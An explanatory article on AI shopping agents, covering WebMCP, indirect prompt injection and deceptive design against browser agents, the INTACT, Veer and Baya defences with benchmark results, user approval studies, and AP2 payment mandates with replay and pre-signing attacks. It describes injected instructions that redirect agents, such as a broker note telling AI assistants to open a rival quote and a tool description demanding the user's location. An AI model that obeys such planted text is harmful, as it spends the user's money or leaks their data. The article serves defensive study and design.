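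WebMCP is a Community Group draft, not a W3C standard. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), the latest text is dated 26 August, and the part on forms exists only as an explainer. Tiwari adds that the July draft moved the API from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`, so many online tutorials are out of date.

The group wants to move the work to a W3C Working Group, which can produce standards. In June, Farolino reported that Apple's early feedback was to move it out of its current group, while Mozilla's representative had no strong opinion but thought it made sense to advance. According to W3C's minutes, by 20 August the reviews of the design's architecture and privacy had produced no official response, and work on its security threats was still under way.

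Some of W3C's architecture reviewers asked whether the web needed a separate interface. W3C TAG's *Incubation*, the record of their review, includes a suggestion that sites describe actions through the accessibility tree, which agents already read. A reviewer objected that some developers were already putting text meant for agents into labels meant for users of assistive technology. That is a good reason to keep the two kinds of text apart, since a blind customer shouldn't have to listen to instructions written for software.

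Chrome is running an origin trial, which lets sites use an experimental feature with real visitors for a limited time. The trial is planned for versions 149 to 156, with release estimated for version 157, according to Chromestatus, where Google tracks new browser features. Chromestatus lists no position on the feature from the makers of Firefox's and Safari's engines. On 7 October 2026, Chrome for Developers was still inviting sites to join and said the API could change. Edge's trial expires on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *WebMCP* page.

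It isn't clear how many agents use the tools. Tiwari wrote on 27 August that no mainstream agent, including ChatGPT, used them. A day later, Jones wrote that OpenAI reviews each call to a site's tool and asks the user to confirm sensitive calls, which suggests that at least one OpenAI product already supports the tools. Google said in May that Gemini in Chrome would support them soon.

### The site still writes the tools

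With WebMCP, the agent calls a tool instead of encountering the ticked box, but the airline writes that tool. The airline could describe `book_flight` as "Books the selected flight with standard protection" and add €12 to every order. It could also rename the `insurance` input `flexible` and recommend setting it to true. The agent learns what the tool does mainly from this text, and a call to the tool doesn't show whether the text was accurate.

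*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the cruder example of a weather tool whose description contains an order to hand over the user's location. Jones mentions a June 2026 preprint in which researchers redirected agents by changing how tools were registered and described. The researchers used a substitute for the browser's own implementation, so Chrome may behave differently. A page can also change a tool during a task, and Jones advises agent developers to have their software review the tool again when that happens.

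Ordinary pages can mislead too, and a false tool description is easier to prove than a confusing layout. If the agent keeps the description, the inputs it sent and the result, Mara can compare them with her bill. The airline would struggle to explain a €12 policy on an order sent with `insurance: false`. This works only if the inputs include the choice. The airline could dispute the meaning of a vague phrase like "standard protection" as easily as it could dispute the meaning of the ticked box.

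The airline may also offer agents less than it offers people. Lù and colleagues treat this as a safety feature, since it can keep an agent from deleting an account by mistake. But WebMCP doesn't require a minimum set of tools, so an airline could publish a tool for buying tickets and none for cancelling them, or leave out the cheapest fare. If the airline profits from selling insurance through a ticked box, it has little reason to make the insurance easy for agents to refuse.

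Mara's agent can usually go back to the ordinary page when a tool is missing, which limits how much a site gains by leaving tools out. The agent then has to deal with the ticked box again. Sites that ban agents from their pages can prevent it from going back at all.

Even a well-made tool doesn't show the site the user's reasons. Suppose the airline receives a call with `insurance: true`. Mara may have asked for insurance, the agent may have guessed that she would want it, or the model may have misread her instruction. The call is the same in all three cases. In the August minutes, Yoav Weiss wanted site owners to be able to answer questions such as "Did the user achieve what they were trying to do?" Farolino replied that sites want to know this even outside WebMCP, and suggested a broader reporting system that WebMCP could feed into.

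The airline could add an input called `reason`, but the model would write the answer, which could be wrong in the same way as the order. More detail could also work against Mara. If the tool asked for her maximum price and her agent answered truthfully, the airline would learn that she was willing to pay €300 for a flight it had been about to sell her for €280.

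## How can an agent keep to the user's request when the page pushes it elsewhere?

Mara's agent knows from the start that she wants a return flight for at most €300, with no extras. But it also has to read the airline's page, and the model receives her request and the page in the same form. Before each step, the harness (the code that connects the model to the browser) puts together one long text, which might include these lines:

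```
Book a return flight for at most €300, with no extras.
[14] Return flight, €280
[15] Checkbox, ticked: Travel insurance, €12 (recommended)
[16] Button: Pay
```

The model processes the user's request and the page together as tokens and calculates its next output from all of them. Developers can mark where the request ends and the page begins, and train the model to give the request priority. But that priority is only a learned tendency. No rule in the software stops the word "recommended" on the page from outweighing "no extras" in the request. An agent that reads screenshots has the same problem, because the page's words still reach the model inside an image.

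Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that what an element can do in a browser depends on its type and origin. A paragraph can't open another page the way a link can, whatever its text. The harness removes this distinction when it turns the page into plain text or a picture. Text in a paragraph can then lead the model to make a purchase with Mara's session and permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none.

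### Injected instructions and deceptive design

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as inserting instructions into a page to redirect an agent's answer or actions away from the user's request. The attacker doesn't need to contact the agent or own the site, and can place the instructions in a product review, an advert or a forum post. According to Iqbal, hidden instructions on Reddit have led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. Since 92% of pages contain third-party content, most give attackers some opening.

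Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, steers users through the interface. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) lists its main mechanisms as nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. The ticked insurance box is an example of sneaking. The site's owner usually creates this pressure and profits from it, and the design may have been aimed at people long before agents began using the site.

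Both make it harder to tell who is responsible for an act, even when nothing is forged. The request signature and the delegation token can be genuine when the page leads Mara's agent to buy something else. The airline's log is then accurate, but it ties Mara and the operator to a purchase that neither of them asked for. With an injection, the log doesn't identify the person who planted it.

Injections and deceptive design can both mislead agents, at rates that vary widely with the model and the test. *INFUSE* (2026) found that injections compromised 19.6% of attacked runs on average, mostly with small models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate was only 8.4%, but its success on users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) cites one test in which agents fell for individual deceptive patterns 41% of the time and another in which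 more than 70% of tasks had undesirable outcomes.

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested three published warnings on a small open model. With the warnings, attacks succeeded in roughly nine out of ten runs, at least as often as without them. A warning about deceptive design worked better in tests by Yang and colleagues, cutting the failure rate on one set of tasks from 29.5% to 17.0%. The two tests used different models and different threats, so they don't show which explains the difference in results. Three defences from autumn 2026 put controls around the model instead of relying on it to resist manipulation.

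### Holding each element to what it could do in a browser

Iqbal built a system called INTACT that gives the agent back the distinctions a browser makes. Its threat model is an attacker who controls some third-party content on the page, such as an advert or an embedded frame. The site's owner is assumed to be honest, and the attacker is assumed to be able to talk the model into anything. INTACT works in four steps:

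1. As the page loads, it records which party's script created or changed each element.
2. It combines this provenance with the page's code and accessibility tree in a structure called GenTree. The entry for each element shows where it came from and what it can do, such as take a click or send a request.
3. It picks out the part of the page that matters for the task and shows the model one element at a time. The model also sees the user's request and a list of the steps chosen so far, but no text from other elements. It decides whether the task needs this element and what to do with it.
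4. The harness carries out the plan. It rejects any step that the element couldn't support in a browser, and it asks the user before acting on a third-party element.

An injected note can therefore influence only the decision about the note itself. In one of Iqbal's examples, a user wants to open Insurer A's quote on a comparison page. Insurer B's script is not malicious, but it passes on promotional text from brokers, and one broker has added an instruction for AI assistants to open B's quote instead. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, opened B's quote. INTACT also read the note, but its decision about the note couldn't trigger a click on a link elsewhere, so it opened A's quote.

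Recording provenance takes extra work because browsers attribute anything a script writes into a page to the page's owner. On 1,270 real landing pages, this standard attribution missed 58.7% of the third-party elements that GenTree identified.

For the security test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model, gpt-6-luna, to obey injected instructions. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and each of those would at most have produced a question for the user.

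Attacks that tried to send the agent to some other element got through in 8 of 545 attempts, while those that tried to draw it to the attacker's own fields and buttons got through in 132 of 546. Seen alone, an attacker's "Continue" button looks like the next step of a form. INTACT's planner never copied the data these attacks were after, because it couldn't see that data while deciding on the attacker's field. But whether the click went ahead would depend on the user's answer.

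The evidence on usefulness is weaker, because Iqbal had a model judge the plans instead of carrying them out. The judge rated 56.2% of INTACT's plans appropriate, compared with 59.3% of the conventional ones. Iqbal reports that isolation reduced functionality on 3.7% of tasks, the 40 where only the conventional plan was appropriate. But the judge reached a verdict on both plans in only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. The planner also can't compare values across elements, which is a serious handicap for finding the cheapest flight.

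The median planning time per task rose from 2.5 seconds to 83, and the cost roughly doubled to $0.0045. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

### Checking what a click will cause

INTACT assumes the airline's site is honest. Yang and colleagues use a system called Veer to deal with sites whose own interface is deceptive. In their opening example, which is close to Mara's, an agent clicks "Checkout" as the user wanted, but the site has added a warranty to the order, so the result is wrong.

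Veer examines each action that the agent proposes before the browser carries it out. If Mara's agent were about to press "Pay", the process would go like this:

1. Veer extracts from her request what she authorised and the limits she set. Every entry has to quote her own words, and nothing on the page can add to the list.
2. It notes the relevant state of the page, including facts from earlier pages. Here that means the €280 fare and the ticked box.
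3. A model predicts what the click would commit her to, a flight and a €12 policy, and classifies the result as authorised, unauthorised or uncertain.
4. The policy is unauthorised, so Veer defines a correction. The insurance has to go, while the chosen flight and the passenger's details have to stay.
5. It plans the whole correction before changing anything, then carries it out and checks after each step that the page changed as expected.
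6. The agent takes over again and can press "Pay".

The two test sets, TrickyArena and WebDecept, contain mock sites with known deceptive patterns. TrickyArena has 88 cases with one pattern and 68 with several. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes WebDecept, which alters the pages of a test shop while the agent is using them. WebDecept combines 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception, for a total of 315 cases.

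One of the seven slips a donation into the cart. The unprotected agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, failed in 37 of 45 cases, and with Veer it failed in none. SafePred, an existing defence that also predicts consequences but leaves the agent to find a better action, failed in 39. TrickyArena's warranty cases are even closer to Mara's, but there are only five of them, of which the unprotected agent failed in one and Veer in none.

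Correcting the page matters as much as noticing the problem. When Veer only blocked unauthorised actions, task success on the single-pattern cases fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. That version would have kept Mara from buying the insurance, but it might not have booked her flight.

Veer still failed all three cases of one confusing pattern on a news site. On WebDecept, it completed 41.0% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for the unprotected agent. Two of the seven deceptions have no defined safe way to finish the task. On the 225 cases involving the other five, Veer raised task success from 50.2% to 57.3%, and no deception worked.

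Yang and colleagues allow Veer eight browser actions of its own per task but don't report how much money or time it takes. They also didn't test it against injected instructions. The model that predicts consequences also reads the page, so planted text might mislead it.

### Writing the plan before reading the page

In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present Baya, an agent whose planning model never receives the page's content. Baya trusts the site's operator and is designed to stop third parties, such as reviewers, sellers and advertisers, from adding actions to the user's task. It does not address "outcome manipulation", such as a seller's text getting the agent to buy a counterfeit instead of the real product.

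1. Before any user arrives, developers write a documented list of functions for the site, the Trusted Website API.
2. The model reads the user's request and this list, but nothing from the live site, and writes a Python program.
3. It tests the program against simulated responses.
4. A separate engine runs the program on the live site.
5. If the program fails, the model receives a restricted error message with no site content in it. It can rewrite the program up to three times.

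For Mara, the core of the program might be:

```
flights = search_flights(route, dates)
affordable = [f for f in flights if f.price <= 300]
choice = min(affordable, key=lambda f: f.price)
book_flight(choice.id, insurance=False)
```

An instruction hidden in a flight's description can't add a fifth line to the program. A false price could still change which flight the program chooses, which would be outcome manipulation. Some programs also call a model while they run, for instance to classify reviews, but that model can't use tools.

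On 84 attack cases from the WASP test set, Baya's attack rate was 0%. An ordinary agent using only the browser averaged 25.5%, and one that also had Baya's functions averaged 16.2%. These averages count every run in which an injection influenced the agent, whether or not the attacker reached the final goal. Attackers rarely reached that goal even without Baya, doing so in only one of twelve combinations of ordinary agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. The test therefore provides little evidence of how many completed attacks Baya prevents. The better argument for Baya is that the attacker's text never reaches the planning model.

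Baya completed 77.8% of 581 ordinary tasks, compared with 55.1% and 66.7% for the other two agents. Chow and colleagues suggest that focused functions and ready-made code make tasks easier. But under attack on a test forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Baya completed fewer of the users' tasks (61.1%) than the ordinary agents did (91.7% and 100%).

The function list is the main obstacle to using Baya on real sites. Chow and colleagues wrote it by hand for each test site. The forum's own programming interface had only 16 functions, enough for about a third of its tasks, so they automated clicks on its pages for the rest. Someone would have to write a list for every airline's site and update it when the site changed, unless sites published reliable tools themselves.

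### Which results can be compared

| | INTACT (GenTree) | Veer | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Third-party content | Deceptive design by the site | Third-party instructions |
| Test set | 1,091 real pages | TrickyArena, one pattern / several patterns / WebDecept | WASP for attacks, WebArena Verified for ordinary tasks |
| Failure rate without the defence | 73.1% | 29.5% / 54.4% / 37.5% | 25.5% (browser), 16.2% (with functions) |
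| Failure rate with it | 12.8%, all as consent requests | 4.5% / 14.7% / 0.3% | 0% |
| Task success without it | 59.3% of plans judged appropriate | 80.7% / 66.2% / 47.6% | 55.1% (browser), 66.7% (with functions) |
| Task success with it | 56.2% of plans judged appropriate | 86.4% / 72.1% / 41.0% | 77.8% |
| Cost per task without it | $0.0021, 2.5 seconds | Not reported | $0.16, 60 seconds (browser); $0.34, 87 seconds (with functions) |
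| Cost per task with it | $0.0045, 83 seconds | Up to 8 extra browser actions | $0.70, 327 seconds |

The numbers within a column are comparable, with one exception. INTACT's 73.1% is the share of attacks that the agent would have carried out, while its 12.8% is the share that would have reached the user as a question. The attackers' success rate in the second case would depend on how often users refused, and could be anywhere from zero to 12.8%.

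Results in different columns can't be compared. Baya's 0% doesn't show that it is safer than Veer, because Veer was tested on deceptive pages and Baya on planted instructions. INTACT and Baya address similar threats, but in INTACT's test Iqbal ordered the model to obey the attacker, while the ordinary agents in Baya's test were free to resist. *BrowseSafe++* adds that converting a page from one format to another can remove or alter an injection. An agent that reads screenshots may therefore not face the same attack as one that reads code. INTACT's cost figures also cover only planning on a single page, while Baya's cover a whole task.

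### Mara's insurance under each defence

INTACT would probably miss the insurance. The box and the "Pay" button both belong to the airline, which INTACT treats as trusted, so the harness would not prompt Mara about either. The model could clear the box on its own initiative, but it receives one element at a time, and the words "Travel insurance" may be in a separate label. Even if an insurer's script had added the box, INTACT would prompt Mara only before acting on it, and leaving a box ticked requires no action.

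Veer is the only one of the three designed for this case, and it would probably catch the mistake. But it relies on the page showing that the insurance is part of the order, so it would miss a policy that the airline's server added without displaying it.

With Baya, the result depends on how the developers wrote `book_flight`. If the function has an input for insurance, as the WebMCP tool did, the program sends `False`. If the developers built the function by automating the ordinary page and overlooked the insurance box, every booking would include the policy. The program's price check wouldn't catch this, because the total is still under Mara's limit.

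### How often do people approve without checking?

A defence can refer cases it can't resolve to the user, as INTACT does for third-party elements. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran from start to finish and let users inspect only the final result, which is too late to stop a payment.

Asking earlier helps only if people can spot a bad request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send a file to the approved auditor looks harmless, but the agent built that file from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

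| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

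More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the last two prompts differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. These volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and they made only twelve decisions each. Someone who has already approved a hundred harmless requests may well be less careful.

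Data from programming tools suggests the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software vendor, gives more direct evidence in a blog post about the same change. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with such a classifier. Commands are also harder to read than a bill, so the numbers may not carry over to shopping.

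Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

A defence should therefore ask the user rarely and make each question easy to judge. INTACT comes close to asking rarely enough, since its rule would not have interrupted 979 of Iqbal's 1,091 harmless tasks. About half of the other 112 involved consent dialogs such as cookie banners, which many people already click through. To make questions easier to judge, the design by Hossain and colleagues quotes the user's original words next to the action's effect. Mara would see "no extras" beside "Travel insurance, €12" and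 would not have to remember what she had asked for.

### When the request itself is vague

Suppose Mara had written only "Book me a return flight for at most €300." Veer could still reject the insurance, because nothing in her request authorises it. For the same reason, it might also remove a suitcase she needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that vague requests can leave Veer uncertain. If it can't resolve the uncertainty, it stops without carrying out the action.

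Chow and colleagues suggest that Baya could ask the user for missing details before it writes the program, when no website has yet had a chance to influence the question. But someone has to notice what is missing, such as a limit on departure times. Chow and colleagues left tasks with vague intents out of their evaluation, so Baya's 77.8% applies only to reasonably clear requests.

The hardest requests are those that let the page decide what the agent should do. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Baya can't support this, because the program would have to take its instructions from untrusted text. Mara might similarly ask her agent to read a conference's travel page and book whatever she needs. If that page calls for travel insurance, her request would cover buying it whether the organiser really requires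 it or a stranger planted the line.

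## How can a user's approval be recorded so that a merchant can check it?

Suppose Mara finds the €292 on her card statement and tells her bank that she never agreed to any insurance. The bank passes the complaint to the airline, which has to show that she authorised the purchase. The airline can produce records of her login, the ticked box and the click on "Pay", but her agent could have done all three without her involvement.

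Her bank may hold better evidence. European rules require banks to check most online card payments with the cardholder, often through a prompt in the bank's app, and to tie the approval to the amount and the payee. If Mara confirmed a payment of €292 to the airline, the bank can show that she accepted the total. The bank's record doesn't include the insurance or what she had asked her agent to buy.

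A mandate is a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or do, which another party can verify. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses mandates. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, reorganised them, so tutorials that mention a cart mandate are out of date.

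### The parties in an AP2 purchase

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles.

| Role | In Mara's booking |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Her agent |
| Merchant | The airline |
| Credential provider | The digital wallet that holds her card |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that takes card payments for the airline |
| Trusted surface | The screen on which she approves the purchase |

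One company can play several or all of these roles. Only the trusted surface must work without a language model. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this is because AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent, including Mara's, as a possible attacker.

AP2 works only if the airline takes part. An agent that clicks through the ordinary booking page and pays with Mara's saved card leaves no mandate behind.

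### Buying while Mara is there to approve

If Mara is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. Her agent puts together a basket with the airline. The airline signs the basket, which commits it to the contents and the price.
2. The agent picks a card from her wallet and drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the airline and covers what she is buying. The Payment Mandate is for the companies that handle the money and covers the amount, the payee and the card.
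3. The trusted surface shows her the contents. She approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the basket it signed and starts the payment.
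6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and processes the payment.

Mara's Payment Mandate might contain these fields, with the amount in cents:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivWhuqf...",
  "payee": { "id": "airline-1", "name": "Example Airline" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 29200, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-7", "type": "card" }
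}
```

The `transaction_id` is a hash of the basket that the airline signed. The Checkout Mandate contains the same hash as `checkout_hash`. If somebody raised the insurance to €15 after Mara's approval, the new basket would produce a different hash and neither mandate would match it. A thief who copied her Payment Mandate couldn't use it for another basket either.

The hash also lets the wallet and the processor link the payment to a purchase without seeing what she bought. But an airline sells a limited range of products, so a processor could hash every likely basket until one matched. AP2 therefore requires the airline to use a signature method that gives a different result each time it signs the same basket.

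At the end, the airline returns a signed Checkout Receipt with an order number or an error, and the processor returns a signed Payment Receipt confirming or refusing the payment. Each receipt contains a hash of the corresponding mandate, so nobody can attach it to a different approval.

### Who signs for Mara?

AP2 allows two ways to sign a user's approval. In the first, Mara has a verifiable credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. She can use the same credential with any number of agents.

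In the second arrangement, the company behind the agent shows Mara the mandate in its own app and signs it with the company's key once she agrees. Under AP2, the company must not let the agent access this key. This is simpler because Mara needs no credential, but she hasn't signed anything herself. If she later claims that the app never showed her the insurance, the evidence against her comes from the company whose app may have been at fault.

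### Buying while Mara is away

Mara might instead ask her agent to watch for a fare of at most €300 and buy it when it appears. She can't approve a basket that doesn't exist yet, so she approves conditions for the purchase. AP2 calls this kind of mandate an open mandate, and one that covers a single finished basket a closed mandate.

The trusted surface shows her the conditions and signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain her agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a flight, it signs the closed mandates with that private key and presents them along with the open ones. The companies that receive them then check that the purchase meets her conditions.

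Her limit of €300 would look like this in the open Payment Mandate:

```
{ "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 30000 }
```

AP2's documentation defines `max` as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50. A developer who followed the example and wrote 300.00 to mean €300 could set a limit of €3.

Other conditions can restrict the payee, the card, the date of payment or the items in the basket. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings Mara back to approve the basket herself.

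### Would a mandate have stopped the insurance?

The answer depends on which mandate Mara gave.

| What Mara approved | What happens to the €292 basket |
|---|---|
| Any basket up to €300 | It passes |
| This exact basket, with the insurance listed | It passes if she approves it |
| One flight from a list of item numbers, and nothing else | It fails if the insurance is a separate item and passes if the airline includes it in the fare |
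| A new "no extras" rule | It fails if the airline doesn't know the rule, but so would a basket with no insurance |

The €300 limit is the easiest to set, but it has the same weakness as any spending cap.

Approving the exact basket helps Mara only if she notices the insurance. If she doesn't, it can make her position worse, because the airline then has an itemised basket with her approval on it. Her bank would probably find that more convincing than a ticked box she may never have seen, which is all the airline would have without a mandate.

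The list of item numbers comes closest to "no extras". AP2's rule for items requires the basket to contain exactly the listed items in the listed quantities, so a separate insurance policy would break the rule. This works well for a pair of shoes with a fixed product number, but it is awkward for flights, because Mara would have to list the acceptable ones in advance and the airline might create a new number for every fare. AP2 also leaves the format of the basket to other standards. If the airline sold a "Flex" fare that included insurance, it would count as one permitted flight under the rule.

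Anyone can define a new condition by publishing its name, its fields and the steps for checking it. A company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. This is safe, but if only a few airlines recognised a "no extras" condition, Mara's agent couldn't buy flights from the others. To check the condition, each airline would also have to label its extras in a form that software can read.

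The wallet and the payment processor check the amount and the payee, but they see only a hash of the basket. Only the airline checks the items, so enforcing the rule again depends on the seller of the insurance. If the airline ignored the rule, the basket it signed would contain insurance that Mara's open mandate did not permit. She could prove the breach later if somebody had kept both records.

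### Using the same approval twice

Suppose the connection drops just after Mara's agent sends its order. The agent gets no confirmation of the booking, so it sends the same mandate again. The mandate is still genuine and hasn't expired, so if the airline checks nothing else, Mara may get two tickets.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied this problem in the first version of AP2. They tested their ideas in a simulation with a mock merchant, where they tried reusing mandates for their original purpose and redirecting them to other tasks and merchants. Their basic checker checked only the signature and the expiry time, which they considered all that AP2 required at the time.

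They then added two checks. One gives every mandate a random value and rejects any mandate whose value has already appeared. The other compares the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with a hash inside the mandate.

| What the checker looks at | Same mandate sent again | Mandate redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Gets through | Gets through |
| These and single use | Stopped | Gets through |
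| These and context | Gets through | Stopped |
| All four | Stopped | Stopped |

The basic checker stopped none of the attacks and the full one stopped all of them. This difference is unsurprising, because the basic checker had no way to detect either kind of attack. The time and memory measurements are more useful. At 10,000 requests per second, checking a mandate took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, with roughly 2.5 spent on the signature and about 1.2 on the two new checks together. The list of used nonces needed around 12 megabytes at its largest, since the checker can delete a nonce once the mandate has expired. The simulation can't fully represent the work of sharing that list among a real airline's servers.

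Version 0.2 dealt with much of the redirection problem by tying each mandate to a basket and a payee, but it protects less well against a mandate being used twice. AP2's rules bar the shopping agent from approving a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The protocol also recommends that ordinary code guard the agent's key. Wallets, card networks and payment processors are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates.

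A spending budget has a similar weakness if two purchases arrive together. Suppose Mara allows €300 in total and her agent submits two bookings of €280 at the same moment. If the wallet checks both before it records either, both appear to be within the budget, and she spends €560. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same flaw in payment limits for human staff. They suggest reserving the money before approving a transaction, so that only €20 is left for the second request.

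### How a bad purchase can have good signatures

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to version 0.2. They scored each from 0 to 10 by averaging a standard security rating with a rating for the risks that agents add, then reducing the result slightly because the attacks hadn't yet appeared in practice. Eight threats scored at least 7.0, the paper's threshold for high risk. Sending a mandate twice scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents that could use it at once.

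Eight independent experts applied the same method to 25 of the threats, and their ratings gave the same risk level as the original in 111 of 120 cases. This is good evidence that people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't show how often the attacks would happen.

In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 and then leaves. The attack works only if the shopping service divides the work among several agents, one of which compares the draft mandate with the user's request.

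1. An update to that agent's instructions has made it too lenient. It now accepts differences from the request if the circumstances seem to explain them.
2. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate, which now has a limit of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money.
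4. The trusted surface shows the user a camera with an expected price of $50, and explains the higher limit as headroom for checkout. The user approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

The merchant changed the limit before the user signed the mandate, so the signature is genuine and everyone who checks the mandate will find that $80 is within the limit.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out when there is no restriction on the payee, and refuse a limit above the one the user gave. Refusing the higher limit is the strongest of these measures because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. But the trusted surface would need a reliable copy of the user's original request, and it can't use a language model to interpret that request.

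Another attack falsifies `risk_data`, the information that helps a bank decide whether to ask for extra proof of identity. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects this data, but Aviv and colleagues found that in Google's sample code the shopping agent fills it in and nobody checks where it came from. A thief with a stolen card number could run his own agent, report a low risk and claim that the cardholder had already passed the extra check.

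Their attacks ran on a test system they built themselves, so a real service might block some of them. They also wrote a scanner to help developers find such weaknesses. It found all six planted threats in one version of the test system, but only three of five in another, where it missed the manipulation of an agent before signing.

### What a signature can show about Mara

Aviv and colleagues write that "a valid signature proves only that the relevant key was used". Establishing what Mara wanted takes several more steps, and cryptography helps with only some of them.

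First, Mara has to be the one who used the key, which is likely if it is kept in secure hardware on her phone and requires her fingerprint. Second, the screen has to have shown her the same thing that the key signed. In an example from AP2's documentation, the sale of a pet rabbit for $150, the agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen in one object and the mandates in another. The two agree in the example, but if a manipulated agent wrote "Flight, €280" for the screen and €292 in the mandate, the trusted surface would have to detect the mismatch.

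Companies had this problem before they used agents. Blackburn and colleagues mention payments that two staff members approve on a screen, while the file sent to the bank contains something else. They propose hashing the exact transaction, having the person approve that transaction, and issuing a permission that works once and only for that hash.

Even if the signed content matches the screen exactly, that doesn't show that Mara read the screen. She may have looked only at the total, or approved out of habit, as many people do with an agent's requests. She may also have read "Flex protection, €12" and taken it for part of the fare. The signed content would be the same in each case. A mandate can record what the trusted surface showed her and when she agreed, which is an improvement on a click, but people can still dispute what she understood.

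### What the other payment schemes record

Several other schemes address parts of the same problem. OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It lets an agent such as ChatGPT complete a purchase through a shop's own systems. In October 2025, Visa worked with Cloudflare to launch its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of request signature as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard launched Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, in March 2026.

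The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is now working on common standards. Google has donated AP2 to it, and according to AP2's documentation, two FIDO working groups, one for agent authentication and one for payments, will continue developing the specification. Version 0.2 is therefore likely to change. The table describes the Visa and OpenAI–Stripe schemes at launch.

| Scheme | What is signed | Who signs | Who checks | What it records about intent |
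|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 0.2 | The basket, and the user's approval of it or of conditions | The merchant signs the basket; the user's credential or the agent's company signs the approval | The merchant, the wallet, the card network and the payment processor | The exact basket, or conditions on price, seller and items |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's web request, with details of the customer and the payment | The agent service | The merchant or a company that handles its traffic | Whether the agent has come to browse or to pay |
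| OpenAI–Stripe Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent platform's requests to the shop; there is no mandate signed by the user | The agent platform | The shop checks the request; the payment provider enforces the limits on the payment token | The shop, a maximum amount and an expiry time |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | The user's instructions and the agent's purchase | The user's credential, then the agent | The merchant and the companies that handle the payment | Conditions similar to AP2's |
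| FIDO Alliance | Still under discussion, with AP2 as a starting point | Still under discussion | Still under discussion | Still under discussion |

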